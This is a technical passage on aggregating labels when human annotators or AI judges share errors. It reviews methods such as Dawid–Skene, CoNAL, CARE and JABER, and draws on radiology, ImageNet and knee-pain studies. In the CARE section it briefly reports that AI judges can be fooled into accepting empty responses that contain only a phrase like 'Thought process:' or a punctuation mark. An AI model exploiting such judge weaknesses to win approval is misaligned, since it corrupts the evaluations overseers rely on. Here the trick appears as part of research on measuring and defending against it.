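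Hard items could produce some of this correlation, since everyone makes more mistakes on them. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much the 100 people disagreed, but differences between groups explained only 7% of the gap between the simulated and actual results with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7%, slightly below majority vote, though it gained 0.8 percentage points on a second dataset. Prompting the models to reason step by step raised the error correlation to 0.46.

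Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer ones on a different task, choosing the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 between models from the same provider.

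In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) found a similar correlation in a commercial labeling project. They used seven models with three prompts each to check statements about products, for example by judging whether a description supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver.

| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
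| Hossain and colleagues, five smaller open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Scarinci and colleagues, seven models with three prompts each | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

A panel with more effective votes does not always make better decisions. Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with five weaker open-weight ones. The panel had 3.8 effective votes, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier models in the table reached 93.3% with only 1.4 effective votes.

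A low correlation can also hide a serious shared weakness. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed and reversed some of the reference answers. They chose pairs where judges biased towards one position on the page had favored the response that the reversal made wrong. As the share of reversed answers rose to 20%, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied number of effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, but the accuracy of decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges fell to 79%. The correlation probably dropped because the other judges were often right where the biased group was wrong.

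These studies all used text. AI models that label images may share errors in the same way, especially if their training data overlap, but the figures above do not measure this.

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panels. This comparison favors people, because the majority of the same 100 people defined the correct answer. If most of them misread a sentence, their shared mistake counted as the correct answer, so any model that read the sentence properly was marked wrong.

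### Shared mistakes in human perception

Measuring the mistakes that labelers share requires a source of truth, such as expert judgment, that is better than other people's ordinary labels. ImageNet, a collection of photographs widely used to train and test vision systems, includes many wild animals. For *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022), 20 specialists checked 13,450 of these photographs and found that 12.3% had the wrong label. Error rates ranged from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

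The errors were concentrated in certain classes. Of the 50 photographs in the class "black-footed ferret", an endangered species that people rarely see, only one or two were labeled correctly. Nearly all the others showed domestic ferrets, most of them indoors. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that domestic ferrets also make up 40% of the class "polecat". ImageNet's final labels do not show how many of the original labelers made each mistake, but independent mistakes could hardly produce a class that is almost entirely wrong in the same way.

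Luccioni and Rolnick think the main cause was the labelers' inexperience. The original labelers were members of the public, and the image search that supplied the photographs relied on the photographers' descriptions, which could also be wrong. A label model would have the same difficulty here as with the hidden person. If most labelers call any ferret-like animal a black-footed ferret, the hidden class that best explains their labels is "ferret-like animal".

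In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 ImageNet photographs of more familiar objects, leaving out most wildlife. Each photograph could have several labels. For 14% of the photographs, the new labels did not include the original one. The annotators then reviewed photographs on which GPT-4o disagreed with their new labels. For about half of those with a single label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. Even careful relabeling had therefore left many errors or omissions. Some may remain, because the annotators worked from a list of classes suggested by vision models and could have missed what those models missed.

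Breast cancer screening results can be checked against later diagnoses, which do not depend on how anyone reads the screening image. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the Netherlands. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's opinion. The first reader found 616 cancers and the second found another 82. Doctors diagnosed 162 more before the women's next screening.

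If the two readers were equally good and erred independently, these figures would mean that each finds about 87% of cancers and both miss only about 13 cancers. The 162 cancers diagnosed later far exceed that, although some were probably invisible or absent at screening. If only a quarter had been visible, both readers would have missed about 40, three times as many as independence predicts.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 cancers found by an Australian screening program. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had independently reported as normal. Experienced radiologists reviewed the earlier images and judged that 24.8% of the cancers had been visible but missed. They knew that each woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to recognize. According to a 2026 review, *Why we still miss breast cancers*,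 nearly half of missed cancers are visible in hindsight. For the rest, as for the person behind the van, the image contained nothing that a reader could have acted on.

People can also miss something large and clearly visible when they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, 24 radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of them did not report it. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. Voting would make this worse, because if five radiologists each independently had the same 83% chance of missing the gorilla, their majority would miss it 96% of the time.

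*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies with more realistic findings. In one, 33 of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules did not report a large breast mass in the same scan. Experience may do little to prevent such misses. When 699 anesthesiologists and residents viewed a chest X-ray containing a gorilla's head, only 34 reported it, and the results differed little with years of practice.

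Hults and colleagues use the term "inattentional blindness" only for failures to notice something unexpected. The gorilla study therefore has limited relevance to labeling pedestrians, because labelers told to mark people expect to find them. It is more relevant to hazards that the instructions do not mention, such as an unusual object on the road.

*The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment closer to the running example. Pammer and colleagues showed people, for 1.5 seconds each, photographs taken from inside a car and asked whether the road was safe. One photograph contained an unexpected person. More than half of the participants did not notice an adult or child standing near the road, and 10% did not notice a child running towards it. Labelers usually have more time, so they would probably miss someone in plain view less often.

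### When disagreement reveals a shared mistake

In most of these studies, at least a few people noticed what the others missed. This suggests that a practical defense is to collect several labels per item and have someone check every item on which labelers disagree.

Scarinci and colleagues provide the best evidence that this can work. Their panel of 21 AI judge configurations was worth only 2.6 independent votes, but its unanimous labels were reliable. An expert checked 400 labels on which the panel's majority agreed with the program that generated the data. The expert overturned 12 of the 300 on which the judges had split and none of the 100 on which they had all agreed.

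Finding no errors in 100 labels is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The task also suited this kind of check because the product description contained everything needed to answer, and both the judges and the expert could read it. The project had no equivalent of a person who is absent from the image.

In Kohli's data, disagreement was a useful but less complete guide to errors. The majority was wrong on 36.9% of the items that divided the judges and on 9.1% of those on which they agreed. Checking every divided item would catch about 251 of the majority's 280 errors, but would require checking 681 of the 1,000 items. The judges were unanimous on the other 29 errors. Similarly, the Dutch mammography program recalled every woman whose two readers disagreed, which let it find the 82 additional cancers that the second reader detected, but not the cancers that both readers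 had missed.

Disagreement between labelers helps more if they are more likely to report a thing when it is there than when it isn't. Someone who reports a gorilla in a CT scan has almost certainly seen one. There is a 60% chance that at least one of five radiologists like those in the study would report the gorilla, and a single report would justify another look.

In the running example, labelers report a person just as often in empty frames as in frames with a hidden person. With five labelers, at least one disagrees with the others on 41% of frames, whether or not anyone is hidden. Checking these frames against the lidar data would find 41% of the hidden people, the same share as checking a random 41% of all frames. In the other 59% of frames with a hidden person, all five labelers agree and are nearly always wrong.

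A label model can also hide useful disagreement. Suppose one labeler notices a shoe under the van and marks "person", while four others mark "no person". The model estimated from ordinary frames that 10% of labels are slips, so it treats the "person" label as another slip and puts the chance of a person at 1 in 2,300. An engineer who checks only the frames that the model marks as uncertain would never see this one. The minority can be right quite often. Hossain and colleagues examined 319 wrong majority decisions on unaltered data and found that removing one group of judges with correlated errors made the majority correct in 104 of them. They knew those decisions were wrong only because they had reference answers.

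## Models with a separate variable for shared error

Some label models use a separate variable for shared error instead of treating every wrong label as an independent mistake. A model can infer this variable from the labels only if the variable affects them differently than the truth does. An error shared by only some labelers usually meets this condition, but one shared by all of them may not.

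### When shared error leaves a trace

Suppose several judges score answers, and each score depends on the answer's quality Q, its length C and some noise:

Jⱼ = aⱼ Q + cⱼ C + noiseⱼ

Here aⱼ is how strongly judge j responds to quality, and cⱼ is how strongly the same judge responds to length. If Q and C are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the covariance between two judges' scores is

Cov(Jᵢ, Jⱼ) = aᵢ aⱼ + cᵢ cⱼ

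If only judges A and B respond to length, only their covariance contains the second term. With enough other judges for comparison, a model can detect this excess covariance and attribute it to something other than quality.

If every judge responds to length twice as strongly as to quality, so that cⱼ = 2aⱼ, the covariance between judges i and j becomes 5aᵢaⱼ. A single hidden factor, Q + 2C, produces the same pattern, so a search for a second factor will not find one. That single factor correlates with quality at only 0.45, however many judges there are. The labelers' shared belief about the person behind the van cannot be detected as a separate factor for the same reason.

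### A confusion matrix for common mistakes

Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, looked for shared mistakes in two datasets labeled by paid online workers. In the LabelMe scene photographs, 61% of annotators labeled a street as "inside city" and 44% labeled open country as "forest". In a collection of music clips, 64% labeled metal as rock.

Their model, CoNAL, gives each annotator an individual confusion matrix, as the crowd layer does, and adds one matrix that all annotators share. The probability that annotator r gives label l to image i, whose true class is k, is

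P(l | k) = ωᵢᵣ θ_common(k, l) + (1 − ωᵢᵣ) θᵣ(k, l)

The weight ω is the probability that the answer comes from the common matrix. A small extra network computes ω from a vector describing the image and another describing the annotator, so an unclear image can raise ω for everyone. Suppose the common matrix turns "street" into "inside city" 60% of the time and the annotator's own matrix does so 10% of the time. The annotator then makes this mistake on 25% of streets where ω is 0.3 and 45% where ω is 0.7.

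If the common and individual matrices are too similar, training cannot separate shared mistakes from individual ones, so Chu and colleagues add a reward for making the matrices differ. On LabelMe, the reward raised CoNAL's accuracy from 85.7% to 87.1%, compared with 85.3% for the best competing method and 83.3% for the crowd layer. CoNAL's lead over the best competitor was larger where annotators often made the same mistake. It classified 67% of open-country photographs correctly, compared with 54% for the best competitor.

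CoNAL treats annotators as independent once the image and its true class are fixed. It chooses a matrix separately for each annotator, and their mistakes are correlated only because ω is higher for some images than for others. Chu and colleagues normalize the two vectors that determine ω. If this means scaling them to length one, as it usually does, ω lies between 0.27 and 0.73, and the correlation between two annotators' errors within a class cannot exceed 0.21. The average correlation between the errors of Kohli's nine language models, measured across all classes, was 0.39.

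CoNAL's loss, like the crowd layer's, does not use information about which annotators agreed on the same image. If all annotators mislabel a recognizable kind of street as "inside city", the network can fit their labels equally well by learning the mistake.

### Biases that groups of annotators share

Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, compared how pairs of demographic groups labeled the same Wikipedia comments. Native English speakers marked 16.9% of the comments as toxic, and non-native speakers marked 11.8%. Annotators over 30 marked 15.1%, and younger ones marked 12.5%.

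Their model, GroupAnno, draws each annotator's hit rate from a distribution with the mean

mean hit rate = overall average + effects of the annotator's groups + individual effect

GroupAnno treats the rate of correct "no" answers in the same way. Labels from the whole group then help estimate the error rates of an annotator who has labeled only a few items. In two simulations with known answers, GroupAnno recovered 92.5% and 92.6% of the true labels. The closest competitor, a version of Raykar and colleagues' method, recovered 91.1% and 91.6%.

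GroupAnno can assign two native speakers similar error rates, but like Dawid–Skene, it treats their errors as independent given the true label. A difference between groups also does not show which group is right. Liu and colleagues used the majority vote as the truth when they tested whether the groups' error rates differed, so labels that reflected a bias shared by most annotators counted as correct.

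### How CARE separates quality from bias

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses unexpected agreement directly. It combines scores from many AI judges and allows for several hidden factors. One is quality, and the others are confounders, such as a shared preference for long answers.

CARE begins with the precision matrix Θ, which is the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix. For normally distributed scores, an entry of Θ is zero when two judges' scores are unrelated once we know the scores of all the others. If we could also observe the hidden factors, most entries would be zero, because few judges have a direct link to each other. Leaving the factors out adds a second pattern:

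Θ = S − L

S is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero, and it records the direct links, for example between two versions of the same language model. L contains the effects of the hidden factors. Its rank is low because it has no more independent components than there are factors. CARE estimates both matrices by minimizing

½ ‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ ( ‖S‖₁ + τ ‖L‖∗ )

The first term measures how far S − L is from the observed matrix. The second, ‖S‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in S, and penalizing it pushes weak links to zero. The last, ‖L‖∗, is the sum of the singular values of L, and penalizing it discourages unnecessary factors. The settings γ and τ control the strength of the penalties.

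The next step depends on the type of score. For continuous ratings, a version called CARE-SVD splits L into directions, each with a weight for every judge. It treats the strongest direction as quality and combines the scores using that direction's weights.

For yes-or-no answers and preferences, CARE-Tensor assumes that quality and the confounder each take two values. This gives four hidden states, such as "good and long" or "bad and short". The method then has four steps:

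1. Use S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between groups.
2. For every trio with one judge from each group, multiply the three scores and average the product over all items. The results form a three-way table, or tensor.
3. Break the tensor down into four components, one per hidden state. Each component gives the state's share of the items and every judge's average score in that state.
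4. Decide which two states count as high quality, and use Bayes' rule to find the probability that an item is in one of them.

This extends the earlier solution for three labelers, with groups in place of individual labelers and four states in place of two classes. The three groups' scores must be independent once the state is fixed. In a simulation with 12 judges, groups that kept directly linked judges together reduced the error in the estimated average scores more than tenfold compared with random groups. For four states, Kruskal's condition requires the groups' ranks to add up to at least ten. A group's rank cannot exceed its number of judges, so meeting the condition requires at least ten judges.

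### Results on 12 benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on twelve text datasets, six with numerical ratings and six with yes-or-no answers or preferences. The judges were 11 to 20 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters each. The reference answers came mostly from people.

CARE-SVD had the lowest error on all six rating datasets. The largest reduction compared with majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, a set of ratings of AI assistants' answers. However, majority vote is a weak baseline for numerical ratings. Averaging the judges' scores achieved most of that reduction, and CARE-SVD's error was only 9% lower than with averaging. The mean reduction across the six datasets, calculated from the published scores, was about 18% compared with majority vote and 15% compared with averaging.

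The results on the other six datasets were more mixed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (preferred answer) | 51.7 | 54.6 | 58.0 | 56.4 |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | 69.1 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| PKU-Better (better answer) | 70.1 | 55.1 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| PKU-Safer (safer answer) | 69.8 | 54.8 | 69.0 | 73.1 |
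| SHP (preferred answer) | 62.6 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Summarize (preferred summary) | 60.0 | 70.5 | 69.5 | 81.4 |

CARE-Tensor beat both majority vote and Dawid–Skene on every dataset, while CARE-SVD did worse than majority vote on three. On the two PKU datasets, Dawid–Skene scored 15 percentage points below majority vote. This could happen if the hidden class that best explained the judges' agreement reflected a preference they shared instead of the right answer.

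CARE can fit its factors without true labels, but Zhao and colleagues used some to get these results. They set aside 15% of the data and chose the penalty strengths that performed best on it.

They also tested an error that affects many judges at once. Some language models accept a response as correct when it contains only a phrase such as "Thought process:" or a punctuation mark. Majority vote accepted between 44% and 67% of such responses, depending on which of six tricks was used. CARE-Tensor accepted none for two of the tricks, but 37% to 50% for the other four.

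### Which hidden factor is the truth

Finding several factors leaves their meaning undetermined, because L depends only on how the judges' sensitivities to the factors, called loadings, combine in pairs. For example, if judge A has loadings of 0.8 and 0 on two factors, and judge B has 0 and 0.6, L is the same as if A had 0.57 and 0.57 and B had −0.42 and 0.42. Rotating the factors in this way changes their meaning without changing the fit.

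CARE-SVD rules out such rotations by assuming that the loadings are orthogonal, meaning that the products of each judge's two loadings add up to zero. If no loading is negative, this is possible only when no judge responds to both factors. The assumption therefore fails if the judges who recognize quality also prefer long answers. Zhao and colleagues prove that small violations cause only small errors. For larger violations, they suggest subtracting the weights of the other factors from those of the quality factor. In simulations, this helped when the factors overlapped and made results slightly worse when they didn't.

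CARE-Tensor avoids the rotation problem because, under its assumptions, only one set of components fits. But in both versions, the mathematics alone doesn't determine what each factor represents. By default, CARE treats the strongest direction the judges share as quality, and CARE-Tensor uses the same direction to choose the two high-quality states.

This rule worked well on the rating benchmarks. CARE found more than one usable factor in four of the six datasets, and the strongest factor gave the lowest error in all four. On Yelp reviews, for example, the error was 0.69 with the strongest factor and between 0.96 and 1.13 with the other factors.

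The rule fails when the shared bias is stronger than the signal. Suppose four judges respond only to quality, with a loading of 1, and eight respond only to length, with a loading of c. If all judges are equally noisy, each factor's strength depends on the sum of its squared loadings, which is 4 for quality and 8c² for length. Once c exceeds 0.71, length becomes the stronger factor and CARE would report it as quality, even if each of the eight judges responds less strongly to length than the other four do to quality.

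CARE offers two other rules. The first selects a factor that affects many judges to a similar degree, which here would also be length. The second compares the factors with a small set of human ratings and would correctly identify quality.

A simulation by Zhao and colleagues shows the same failure. In each of three groups of 12 scores, three scores depended only on quality, eight only on the confounder and one on both. As the confounder grew stronger, CARE-SVD, majority vote and averaging all fell toward chance accuracy. CARE-Tensor remained accurate, but the researchers gave it the correct groups and used a small labeled set to identify the quality states.

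### Equal fit, different error rates

Medical statisticians met a similar problem two decades earlier. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, examined models that allow the results of diagnostic tests to depend on each other even among patients with the same disease status. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, name two common types. A Gaussian random effects model gives each patient a continuous quantity, such as disease severity, that shifts the results of all the tests. A finite mixture model divides patients into distinct kinds, some easier to diagnose than others.

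According to an NIH research summary, Albert and Dodd showed that the estimated error rates vary with the type of dependence the analyst assumes, although the analyst can rarely tell from the data which type is right. *Latent Class Analysis* reports that later simulations by Erosheva and Joutard confirmed this.

Different error rates can fit the same labels. Suppose labelers mark "person" with a probability of 0.9 on 20% of frames, 0.5 on another 10% and 0.1 on the remaining 70%. A model can infer these three groups from the labels, but not whether the middle group contains faintly visible people or something that only looks like a person.

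| | Middle group contains people | Middle group is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a person | 30% | 20% |
| Labelers' hit rate | 77% | 90% |
| Labelers' false-alarm rate | 10% | 15% |

Both explanations fit exactly. CARE-Tensor requires the same choice among its four states. Two of them count as high quality, and the six ways to choose those two fit equally well but generally give different error rates for the judges.

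### When another check adds nothing

In *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) consider what to do next with an item that already has a label, whereas the models discussed so far work with a fixed set of labels. Their system can accept the label, ask another judge to inspect it, request a new label, send the item to a more reliable arbiter or leave it unresolved. It jointly estimates whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is active. The bias stays the same across all checks of an item.

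The probability that an inspecting judge supports the label is

σ(w + d·u) if the label is correct, and σ(−w + d·u) if it is wrong

where σ is the S-shaped function from GLAD, w is the judge's ability to tell right from wrong, and d is the strength of a bias in the label's favor. The variable u is 1 if the bias is active and 0 if it isn't. With w = 1 and d = 2, the probabilities of support are:

| | No bias | Bias in favor of the label |
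|---|---|---|
| Label is correct | 73% | 95% |
| Label is wrong | 27% | 73% |

A model that ignores the bias multiplies the odds that the label is correct by 2.7 for every supporting judgment and divides them by 2.7 for every objection. If the label is wrong but the bias favors it, 73% of judgments support it. After 20 judgments, a model that started at even odds will typically favor the wrong label by about 10,000 to 1. Yang and colleagues prove that this confidence approaches certainty whenever d is greater than w, that is, when the bias makes judges more likely than not to support a wrong label.

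Including the bias in the model prevents this false certainty, but it does not make repeated inspection informative. In the table, a correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias both receive 73% support. Inspections therefore never change the relative odds of these two explanations. If the label initially has a 70% chance of being correct and the bias has a 25% chance of being active, the probability that the label is correct approaches

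(0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 87.5%

and stays there. The two explanations match exactly only when d = 2w, but a near match is almost as bad. If d were 2.1, it would take about 3,000 inspections to change their relative odds by a factor of 20.

Real judges can come very close to this point. On a deliberately difficult part of LLMBar, a test set for AI judges, follow-up judgments supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones. At these rates, doubling the odds that a choice was correct would take about 160 supporting judgments in a row, even if the judgments were independent.

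A new label can help if the bias affects it to a different degree. Suppose the new labeler has w = 1.2 and d = 0.8. The new label then agrees with a correct, unbiased label 77% of the time, but with a wrong label that the bias favors only 40% of the time. Agreement raises the probability that the original label is correct from 87.5% to 93%, and disagreement lowers it to 73%. If d is again exactly twice w, the new label does not help distinguish the two explanations either.

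Yang and colleagues assume that w, d and the initial probability of bias are known. In practice, someone has to estimate them from items with known answers. The researchers used 16 such items to prepare a test on 40 factual claims, eight of which started with a wrong label. They gave the judges a possibly misleading background account of each claim. JABER made no errors, and the model that ignored shared bias made one. But a fixed order of checks, chosen in advance using JABER's model, did as well as JABER.

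One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published on that date, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. The background account wrongly gave the date as September 22. An inspecting judge and a new labeler both relied on that account, and the new label helped raise JABER's estimated probability for the wrong label, "supported", to 76%. JABER then sent the claim to the arbiter, which searched for evidence without seeing the account and restored the correct label.

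## Evidence that can correct a shared mistake

JABER's arbiter could correct the label on *The Hobbit* because it did not rely on the account that had misled the other judges. Finding the person behind the van takes the same kind of evidence, an observation that depends on the state even among frames on which the labelers hold the same belief. If B is the shared belief and E the new observation, Bayes' rule gives

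odds of a person given B and E = odds given B × P(E | person, B) / P(E | no person, B)

Labelers believe that 76 of every 100 frames are empty, but 6 of those 76 contain a person, so the odds that such a frame contains a person are 6 to 70. Another label from someone looking at the same image does not change these odds, because labelers make mistakes equally often whether or not the van hides someone. An observation that is ten times as likely when someone is there as when no one is raises the odds to 60 to 70.

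### Gold labels

A gold label might come from an engineer who reviews the lidar scan and the next few seconds of video. With gold labels, we can measure a labeler's error rates by counting mistakes instead of inferring them from patterns of agreement. In 1,000 randomly chosen frames of the running example, about 300 contain a person, and an ordinary labeler marks about 222 of them. That gives a hit rate of 74%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

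A few gold labels also settle which hidden class is which. Hanada and Futami must assume that one designated annotator does better than chance, but an engineer with gold labels can check this. Suppose the annotators' labels fit two solutions, one in which labeler A marks 90% of people and one in which A marks 10%. If A marks a person in a frame known to contain one, that frame favors the first solution by 9 to 1, and two such frames favor it by 81 to 1. Human ratings can serve the same purpose in CARE.

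Gold labels can make it possible to detect dependence between labelers' errors that can't be seen in ordinary labels. Two labelers both mark the person in about 31 more of the 300 frames than expected if their errors were independent, a gap of more than three standard errors.

The sample is most useful for calibrating the panel as a whole, because Dawid–Skene remains far too confident even with each labeler's correct error rates. About 449 of the 1,000 gold frames have five "no person" labels, and about 35 of those contain a person. This gives the engineer the true rate, 7.9%, without assuming that the labelers' errors are independent. The sample doesn't show which of the other unanimous frames contain a person, so all of them get the same 7.9% probability.

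All of this requires the gold labels to be right. Nakamura points out that methods for correcting machine annotations with human labels generally assume the human labels contain no errors. In simulations where they did, one existing method gave substantially biased results. A careful second annotator who sees the same still image would introduce this kind of error by confirming that the road behind the van is empty. Correction also reduces precision. In Nakamura's example of congressional speeches, the standard error was 0.003 when the classifier's predictions were used directly and 0.020 when they were corrected with human labels. The smaller figure is misleading because it leaves out the classifier's bias.

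### Why random checks miss rare blind spots

The running example is generous, because 6% of its frames contain a hidden person. Suppose instead that a blind spot affects a share r of cases. The chance that n random checks include none of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a blind spot in 0.1% of cases, the figures are:

| Random checks | Average number of cases found | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
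| 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

If a problem affects 1,000 frames in every million, an engineer who checks 1,000 frames has a better than one in three chance of seeing no sign of it. Finding a single case may not help much either, because it looks like an ordinary slip. Even after 10,000 checks, the standard error is about a third of the estimated rate.

Checking frames where the problem is likely to occur greatly reduces the number of checks needed. Suppose 0.1% of all frames hide a person, always beside a tall parked vehicle, and such vehicles appear in 2% of frames. Then 5% of the frames with these vehicles hide someone, and 59 checks among them have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. But someone has to suspect parked vehicles first. A second sensor can give them a reason to, for example when lidar detects an object where every label marks the road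 as empty.

### Outcomes and other instruments

A project can also collect evidence that doesn't depend on a labeler's judgment of the image. Examples include biopsies, later frames that show someone stepping out from behind a van, and lidar data that show a shape the camera missed.

These instruments make errors too. Say that an instrument detects a share d of hidden people and raises a false alarm on a share f of empty frames. If a share h of the frames that labelers believe to be empty hide someone, then

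share of these frames flagged = h d + (1 − h) f

This single equation has three unknowns. If h is 7.9%, a lidar detector that finds 95% of hidden people and raises false alarms on 2% of empty frames would flag 9.3% of the frames. One flag in five would be wrong, and an engineer who took the flags as the truth would overestimate the number of hidden people.

Knowing d and f solves the problem. A controlled trial could measure both by placing people behind parked vans. Another option is to use three instruments whose errors are independent given the state. The formulas for three labelers then apply to the instruments, which respond to the person regardless of what the labelers believe.

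Each source of evidence has gaps. Someone who waits behind the van until the car has passed never appears in a later frame. If only half of the hidden people step into view, the estimated share of frames with a hidden person would be 3% instead of 6%. Later frames can also lead to overcounting, when a person arrives after the labeled image was taken. Biopsies mainly cover lesions that someone already found suspicious. Lidar can share the camera's blind spot, as in Waymo's Santa Monica collision.

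### Training on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, trained a network on an outcome instead of an expert's judgment. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4 and was developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain, or the scale may leave out damage that the X-ray shows. If the scale leaves out damage, all radiologists who use it miss the same damage, and collecting more grades would not reveal the mistake.

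The data came from 4,172 patients who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They had X-rays and filled in pain questionnaires at up to five visits over four years. The questionnaire scores each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. Pierson and colleagues trained the network on 2,877 patients to predict this score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295. During training the network also learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features the radiologists had recorded, so their labels still had some influence on it.

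They then compared patients whose knees looked equally bad, first according to the grade and then according to the network's prediction. If differences in the knee explain a gap in pain between two groups, the gap should shrink in such a comparison.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same network prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
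| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap in pain and the network's prediction for 43%. The network probably did better by finding overlooked damage, rather than by, for example, inferring a patient's race from the X-ray. Its prediction tracked pain better than the grade did within every racial, income and education group, and still predicted pain after adjustment for all three characteristics. The grade and the 18 other features that radiologists already record together explained only 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, so the network had not simply reweighted them.

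The mix of patients in the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients reduced the racial gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on diverse groups of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much on average.

The result could affect treatment, because patients with worse grades are more likely to receive a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule for surgery that required severe pain and a severe-looking X-ray. When they replaced the grade with the network's prediction, while counting the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. They call this analysis speculative because they did not observe how surgeons decide or whether the additional patients would benefit.

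Pain scores are also reports, and examining the knee cannot verify them. Two people with the same damage may feel different pain or describe it differently. The scores are useful here because patients' errors have different causes from radiologists' errors. Influences unrelated to the X-ray, such as a bad week, mostly average out over thousands of patients. These influences also limit how well any X-ray can predict pain, which helps explain why the network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade.

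Influences that leave a trace in the image don't average out. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which networks used knee X-rays from the same patient collection to "predict" whether people avoided beer or refried beans. The knee contains no such information, so the networks must have picked up something else in the images that correlated with diet. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) suggest that one shortcut to predicting patient outcomes is to recognize the clinical center, because patients and their results differed between centers.

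Pierson and colleagues tested for this shortcut by training on four of the five recruitment sites and testing on the fifth. Averaged over the five choices of test site, the prediction explained 13% of the variation in pain, compared with 14% for the original network, and accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grade. A shortcut tied to particular sites therefore can't explain most of the result. But the researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network relied on, so the study doesn't identify anything specific for radiologists to add to their scale.

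### A labeler who sees something else

The missing evidence may already be among the labels, if one labeler had a better view. Add a labeler to the running example who also sees the lidar data and is right 95% of the time, whether or not a person is present. On one frame, the five ordinary labelers enter "no person" and the informed labeler enters "person". Three kinds of frame could produce these labels:

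- person in plain sight: 0.24 × 0.1⁵ × 0.95 = 0.000002
- person hidden in the image: 0.06 × 0.9⁵ × 0.95 = 0.0337
- nobody there: 0.70 × 0.9⁵ × 0.05 = 0.0207

The chance that someone is there is therefore about 0.0337/0.0543, or 62%. Dawid–Skene puts it at 0.004%, or 1 in 24,000.

The model misestimates the informed labeler's error rates because its hidden class is still the belief that the other five share. Out of 1,000 frames, the others believe 760 are empty, and the informed labeler marks "person" on 92 of those. 57 of these marks are correct and 35 are false, but the model counts all 92 as errors and estimates a false-alarm rate of 12.1% instead of the true rate of 5%. It estimates that the informed labeler is right 89.6% of the time and the others 90%, while the figures measured against the actual state are 95% and 85.2%.

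Dawid–Skene uses these estimates to combine the votes. The prior odds that a person is present are 0.24/0.76. Each of the five "no person" labels divides them by 9, and the informed label multiplies them by only 0.95/0.121, or 7.8, leaving odds of 0.00004. No test of fit would detect the error, because the six labelers' answers are independent given the shared belief.

These labels alone can't show that the informed labeler is right. The 92 alarms could all be false, or they could all be correct, with the labeler missing a few other hidden people. If this labeler finds hidden people as reliably as visible ones, anywhere from 0% to 12.7% of the apparently empty frames could contain a hidden person.

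A second informed labeler reveals the difference if the two labelers make independent errors. Both would mark "person" on 7.4% of the apparently empty frames, while a model with two classes and independent errors predicts only 1.5%. A model with a third class could separate these frames. The labels still wouldn't show whether that class contains people or objects that look like people in lidar data. Two labelers who read the same scan could both mistake a signpost for a person. A few gold labels from the third class would show which it contains.

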